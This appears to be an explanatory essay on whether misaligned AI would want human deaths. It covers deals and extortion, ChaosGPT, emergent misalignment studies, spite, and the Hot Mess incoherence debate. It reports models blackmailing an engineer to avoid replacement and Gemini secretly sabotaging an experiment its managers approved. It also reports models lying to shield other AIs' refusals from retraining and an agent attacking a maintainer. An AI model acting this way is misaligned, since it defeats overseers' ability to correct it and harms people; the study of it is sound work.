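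However, the AI has to believe that people will keep their promise. If it thinks the chance of this is only 50 per cent, it will want at least 4 per cent. If it thinks the chance is 10 per cent, it will want 20 per cent. Here the people making the offer are the ones who have trouble committing, because a company may replace the AI within months, and the AI has nothing left to bargain with once the company has its confession.

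Developers also routinely test AIs with invented situations, so an AI cannot easily tell whether an offer is real. Lukas Finnveden, who has written about cooperation with misaligned AIs, argues that developers should adopt a policy of honesty towards them. For example, a company could promise never to lie in messages that contain a particular phrase. An AI might learn about the promise during training, but the company also controls what it learns there. Payments that outsiders could verify, or money held by an independent trustee, would be more convincing than the company's word.

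People would also need to check whether the AI had kept its side of the bargain. An AI might confess to one harmless flaw and hide its real aims, or a well-behaved AI might invent a confession to earn the reward. Some work is easier to check than a confession. For example, if an AI reports a weakness in a security system, engineers can see whether it is there.

I think such deals are worth trying, because they could produce evidence of misalignment while the AI is still weak. They will be least effective with the most dangerous AIs, since a strong AI would demand more and has more reason to wait.

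### Why paying can invite more threats

If people will pay an AI not to harm them, AIs have a reason to become able to harm them. Suppose an AI demands 20 and would lose 5 and gain nothing by carrying out its threat. If it always carries out the threat when refused, it profits on average whenever the chance of payment is above 20 per cent. If it can drop a failed threat without loss, even a very small chance of payment makes the attempt worthwhile.

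This objection applies less to an AI that would try to take over whether or not anyone might offer it a deal. An offer gives such an AI an alternative to something it already wants to do. In extortion, the harm is useful to the AI only as a way to get concessions, so it has no reason to make the threat if people will certainly refuse. But people may not be able to tell these cases apart. An AI that wanted a better deal could exaggerate its chance of taking over, or work to improve that chance.

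Developers could reduce this incentive by setting rewards for useful work or information in advance and not raising them for AIs that seem more dangerous. They could also refuse to negotiate under threat, but that policy would be hard to keep when refusal might mean millions of deaths. An AI with a pandemic weapon would know that even a government that has always refused to pay kidnappers might make an exception for it.

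Each side therefore has a reason to commit first. Clifton compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If both swerve, neither gains or loses. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, both lose 10. Without commitments, the game has an equilibrium in which each driver carries on 10 per cent of the time, so they crash on average once in every hundred games. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can force the other to swerve, but if both do this at the same moment, they are certain to crash.

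An AI might be able to commit to a threat faster than a government could commit to refusing its demands. Clifton notes that close monitoring could reveal an attempt to build a doomsday device before it was finished, but that openness also makes a commitment more useful as a threat, because the other side can see it.

Clifton's agenda also includes "surrogate goals" as a way to make failed threats less harmful. An AI that negotiated on people's behalf would care as much about preventing some harmless event as about keeping those people safe. An extortionist could then threaten to cause that event instead of hurting anyone, and if the negotiations failed, nobody would die. This would help only if the extortionist found the harmless threat at least as effective as the original one.

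## Whether an AI could want destruction for its own sake

A threat or a bargain can replace killing only if the AI wants something other than the deaths themselves. Most writers on misaligned AI assume it would want something else, but Greenblatt gives a 4 per cent chance that AIs that had taken over would wipe out humanity because they actively wished to kill or transform people. A person could give an AI such a wish by making destruction its goal. Training could also produce one by accident, as a general hostility or a preference for harming others.

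### When a person supplies the goal

Bengio writes in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that the fastest route to a rogue AI is for someone with the right skills and equipment to build one deliberately and give it the goal of destroying humanity. He calls such people "genocidal humans" and mentions anger, hatred, sociopathy and psychosis as possible causes. They are rare and currently lack the means to cause a global catastrophe. A public recipe for a powerful AI would give them the means, and almost anyone could then set its goal in ordinary language.

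In Bengio's other route, an AI with no ill will pursues a harmless goal that people gave it and adopts a catastrophic subgoal along the way. For example, it might turn most of the planet into computing infrastructure. A military AI ordered to destroy an enemy's computer networks might come to treat the enemy's population as an obstacle. Bengio thinks this route covers more cases, but that people understand it less well than they understand how humans become violent.

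Only the route through genocidal humans gives an AI destruction as its final goal, and the AI may not inherit the person's motive. Asahara, Schwandner and Bartkus each had a further aim, which an instruction to kill everyone would leave out. Killing would then be the AI's whole task even if it was only a means for the person, so the AI would have no reason to accept a substitute for killing.

An instruction can also be too vague. In one of Bengio's examples, people ask an AI to fix climate change, and it kills much of the population because they hadn't made clear enough what counted as harm.

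An early attempt to give an AI a destructive goal came in 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes an open-source project called ChaosGPT, whose instructions were to "destroy humanity", "establish global dominance" and "attain immortality". It was a modified version of Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model choose its own next steps. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* adds that ChaosGPT ran on the older GPT-3.5 and was assigned the role of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI".

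ChaosGPT began by searching Google for the most destructive weapon ever built. It concluded that it needed more power to get one, and that it should gain that power by manipulating people on Twitter, within the law. It only did research and posted tweets. It could not plan far ahead, break into computers, or survive and spread on its own.

ChaosGPT's goals of destroying humanity, dominating it and becoming immortal conflict with each other. It could not dominate people once they were all dead, and because it ran through OpenAI's servers, it would not have outlived the people who maintained them. ChaosGPT planned to tell its followers that humanity was selfish and had to die to save the planet. The Gaia Liberation Front believed much the same thing, but ChaosGPT chose this message to win people over. This looks more like a language model continuing a story about a villain than an agent with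 a terminal motive. The person who typed the goals may have only wanted to make an entertaining video.

The reason a more capable AI followed the instruction would matter. An AI that does whatever its user asks has no interest in the deaths themselves. It would stop if the user repented and cancelled the instruction, so anyone who could change the user's mind could still prevent the attack. An AI whose training had fixed destruction as its goal would carry on after the user repented or died. The user's motive therefore matters only while the user can call the AI off.

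Some people might release a dangerous AI without wanting anyone dead. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* quotes the AI scientist Richard Sutton, who thinks AIs could "displace us from existence" and that people should not resist this. Someone who acted on that view would treat human deaths as a side effect, and the AI they released could have any goal.

Bengio suggests reducing the number of genocidal humans by reducing poverty and injustice and by improving education and mental health care for everyone. These measures are worthwhile anyway, but they would not be enough if Bostrom is right that even halving the apocalyptic residual would lower the risk only slightly. Restricting access to the most dangerous systems would do more, because it would hinder every would-be attacker.

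### Hostility from narrow training

An AI can develop something that resembles hostility even though nobody asked for it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues took OpenAI's finished GPT-4o model and fine-tuned it, which means they trained it a little further, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with a reply that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

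*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), from OpenAI, reports the same effect in models trained on bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When a model trained on wrong answers about cars was asked for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct answers to the same questions stayed aligned. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

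Costa and Vicente (2026) compared four models in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned each model once on insecure code and once on secure code, then asked it eight open-ended questions 30 times each. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more aligned answers.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
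| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The flaws in the code matter, since fine-tuning on secure code did not make the two OpenAI models less aligned. The two Qwen models lost some alignment even with secure code, which suggests that part of their decline came from the fine-tuning itself.

A model can score low on a misalignment test without wishing to kill anyone. Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent to harm or control people, or if it promotes something illegal or unethical. Of their 44 test questions, only five concern power and three concern opinions about humans, while ten are about health. A model can do very badly by recommending bank robbery, which harms people for money.

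The effect also varies between questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would draw bad answers afterward. This suggests that the fine-tuning brings out tendencies the model already had in response to particular questions, rather than installing a single new aim.

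More realistic training has so far produced weaker effects. When Wang and colleagues trained a model in a way that led it to cheat on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. These changes may be more worrying than crude advice about crime.

### A goal, a role or a pattern of text

A fine-tuned model's statement that people should die has several possible explanations, which lead to different predictions. The model might have their deaths as a goal, it might be playing a hostile character, or it might be producing sentences that tend to follow certain kinds of prompt and have no bearing on what it does.

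| Source of the hostile statements | When the setting changes | When the model can act | When honesty would get it shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal | The aim persists | It works towards the deaths | It hides the aim |
| A role | The hostility comes and goes with the cues | It does what the character would do | It may boast anyway |
| A pattern of text | The statements follow certain prompts | Its actions are unaffected | It makes no difference |

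Most of the evidence favours a role. Wang and colleagues used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million simpler components. One component, which they call the "toxic persona", became more active in every misaligned model they examined. According to Costa and Vicente, it responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Wang and colleagues made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned by strengthening this component, and they suppressed the misalignment in misaligned models by weakening it.

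After training that rewarded bad answers, OpenAI's o3-mini sometimes referred in its written reasoning to playing a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT". The training gave the model only a score for each answer and no malicious text to copy, so Wang and colleagues infer that it may have drawn on an idea of a bad character that it already had.

Costa and Vicente think that playing a darker character is only part of the explanation, and that models also become worse at keeping any character distinct. They had each model answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people, ten times for each question. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose an extreme answer 73 per cent of the time, up from 19 per cent. In 109 of 3,000 cases, the same imaginary person's answers to the same question differed by at least four points on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with two cases after training on secure code.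 But secure code also made answers much less stable overall, so fine-tuning itself caused much of the instability.

Misaligned models can also recover quickly. Wang and colleagues reversed the effect of the insecure code with 200 harmless examples, which seems very few if the model had acquired a deep commitment to harming people. But the recovery may be incomplete. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment that trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on a mixture of insecure code and examples of helpful and harmless behaviour. The model looked aligned in standard tests but gave misaligned answers when its instructions placed it in a coding context. It gave more of these answers when the mixture had contained more insecure code.

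A role that depends on cues and a hidden goal that the model reveals only in some settings would both produce this result, and they are hard to distinguish by questioning the model. Still, a model that wanted everyone dead and understood its own position would have a strong reason to keep quiet, so whether a model openly declares hostility is poor evidence of whether it has such a goal.

A role could still be dangerous if the AI playing it had real power. The models in Payne's simulated nuclear crises were playing characters too, and if the missiles had been real, the models' reasons for firing them would hardly have mattered. An AI playing a villain might also ignore the calculations that Christiano and Greenblatt expect an AI to make, such as whether sparing people would use up a billionth of its resources or whether it could run the power grid without them. It might attack too early and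 destroy itself, because villains in stories often do that. On the other hand, developers who noticed the role in time could probably end it more easily than they could remove a goal.

### How training could reward spite

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a more stable form of hostility: spite, defined as a terminal preference for frustrating what others want, at least under some conditions. Spite can be directed at everyone, at a particular group or at those who seem to have done wrong. Punishing wrongdoers only to deter them does not count, because the punishment is then a means to an end.

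Spite can be an advantage in a contest. Suppose two AIs each have 10 points, and one of them can either gain 2 or give up 1 to destroy 5 of its rival's. Taking the gain leaves it ahead by 12 to 10, and doing the damage leaves it ahead by 9 to 5. If developers judge each AI only by its own score, taking the gain is better. If they keep whichever AI is ahead at the end, and luck may still change both scores, a lead of 4 is safer than a lead of 2. Over many rounds, keeping whichever AI is ahead could favour AIs for which a rival's loss has become a goal in itself.

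Training could also favour spite because opponents may give way to an AI that seems willing to suffer large losses in a fight. Shulman imagined an AI deliberately making itself spiteful, but training could produce spite without the AI or anyone else planning it.

An AI that learns by imitating people may also learn spite from them, for example by copying someone who retaliates when retaliation gains nothing. Macé and colleagues write that people rarely want to harm everyone, but that the wish to punish perceived wrongdoers is found everywhere and the wish to harm outsiders has played a large part in genocides. They cite a review suggesting that people who take revenge are not consciously thinking about deterrence, and sometimes act in ways that would not deter anyone. So an AI that learned spite from people would be more likely to want revenge than to want to kill everyone.

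A reasonable habit of punishment might also become excessive because training never tests it. Suppose several AIs cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. If none of them betrays another during training, they never carry out the punishment, so training doesn't correct its harshness. The first betrayal might then set off a response that no developer had seen.

Spite does not lead directly to extinction. Dead people have no plans to frustrate, and someone who wants an enemy to suffer may keep the enemy alive. Macé and colleagues worry partly that a spiteful AI would deliberately create suffering. Spite could still cause mass death by making war more attractive, since an AI that values its opponent's losses may prefer fighting to any deal.

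This is a theory about what training could do, and Macé and colleagues give no example of an AI that has become spiteful in this way. How far it applies depends on how companies train their models, because an AI that learns in tournaments has rivals to harm, while one that solves mathematics problems alone does not. The proposed remedies are fairly simple, such as scoring AIs by their own results rather than by rank, using fewer zero-sum games, and removing vengeful examples from the training data. Macé and colleagues are not confident that these measures would work on an AI that ended up misaligned anyway.

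### Tests in which harm was useful

In the best-known tests of harmful behaviour, the AI had something to gain from it. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes Anthropic's account of a scenario in which its model Claude Opus 4 could read company emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often tried to blackmail him by threatening to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. In June 2025 Anthropic published results for 16 models and stressed that the problem was not unique to its own models.

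This kind of blackmail is a clear case of harm as a means. The model offered to keep the engineer's affair secret if he complied, which makes sense only if it preferred his compliance to his humiliation. If it had only wanted to hurt him, it could have revealed the affair at once.

But the models may not have been calculating as carefully as this suggests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, attributes the blackmail mainly to gaps in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary conversations, with no examples of the model using tools. The paper suggests that Claude, in an unfamiliar situation, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories usually do. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than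 Claude.

The effects of further training fit this explanation. In one experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about AIs behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Across three scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar situations lowered this only to 15 per cent, while examples that also explained the AI's ethical reasons lowered it to about 3 per cent.

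A model can do better on these tests and still have the underlying problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing people after Anthropic trained it on similar scenarios, but it still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than later models did.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 newer models from six developers. The earlier tests included scenarios involving blackmail and murder, but the new ones are mostly about sabotage, fraud and dishonest reports. In one, an AI research assistant has objected to an experiment on the grounds that it would remove another model's ability to withdraw consent, and its managers have overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those. Of the other 11 models tested in this scenario, only one hid an intervention,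 in a single run, while several others interfered openly.

In a second experiment, Lynch and colleagues varied whether a dishonest answer served a purpose. They asked models to judge whether another AI had obeyed its instructions. The other AI had refused for ethical reasons in every transcript, so the correct answer was no. When told that a truthful answer would help train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer 85.6 per cent of the time. When told that a truthful answer would protect the refusals, it did so 16.7 per cent of the time. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74.4 to 3.3 per cent. The models largely stopped lying once it no longer helped, so they were mostly not lying for its own sake.

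These models deceived people to protect other AIs or to preserve behaviour they judged to be good. A misaligned AI could therefore do harm for reasons that many people would share. However, Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for bad behaviour and often adjusted the details to the models they were testing. They ran the sabotage scenario only 20 times per model, which is enough to show that the behaviour recurs but not to estimate how common it would be in ordinary use. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini remarked that the scenario might be a test.

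At least one incident occurred outside a laboratory. A volunteer who maintains a popular programming library rejected an AI agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. Here too, the harm had a purpose. But scenarios built around blackmail or sabotage usually give the AI something to gain from harm, so researchers looking for spite would need to study situations where it gains nothing.

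### Failures that serve no goal

An AI might also cause a disaster without pursuing any consistent aim. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) predict in *The Hot Mess of AI* that advanced AIs will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and that they are less likely to steadily pursue a wrong goal. Deaths in such an accident would be neither an end nor a means. They would not quite be a side effect like the polluting factory's either, since the AI might have been trying to avoid them.

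Hägele and colleagues divide a model's error into bias, which is consistent deviation from the right answer, and variance, which is scatter around the model's own average answer. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has an average squared error of 9, and so does a model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half. The first model's error is all bias, while the second's is all variance because its answers average 10. They define "error-incoherence" as the share of the total error that comes from variance, so it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

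The researchers put science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety to several models, usually at least 30 times each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The effect of a model's size was less clear. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were about as consistent as smaller models or less so, and that trend was noisy.

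Critics accept the finding about long reasoning more readily than the forecast. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that a model that is almost always right could still count as highly incoherent if its few errors were random, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. The measure is therefore weak evidence about whether a capable AI would pursue a goal. Someone from the paper's team replied that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they measured, and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

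Another objection is that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies (*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*). *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* argues that the experiments do not support the conclusion, because something unrelated to the models could also explain the results.

Flexibility can also register as confusion on this measure. A good chess player may win ten games with ten different sets of moves. Gemini interfered with the experiment in various ways, some open and some secret, but in 19 of 20 runs it acted against the same decision. Comparing only its actions would show a great deal of variance and miss the steady purpose visible in what they achieved. The leading models that Hägele and colleagues tested also date from 2025 and are considerably older than those in Lynch and colleagues' scenarios.

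If failures were random, people would be fairly safe from long, complicated plans. A takeover that needed 1,000 steps, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of going irreparably wrong, would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. An AI that could notice and repair its mistakes would do far better. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several attempts at a question reduced the variance, but an AI usually cannot repeat a real-world action until it goes well.

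Randomness gives no such protection when a single wrong action is enough to cause a catastrophe. A tiny chance of catastrophe from each action adds up over many actions, as with Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, but in this case there would be no one to deter, persuade or pay.
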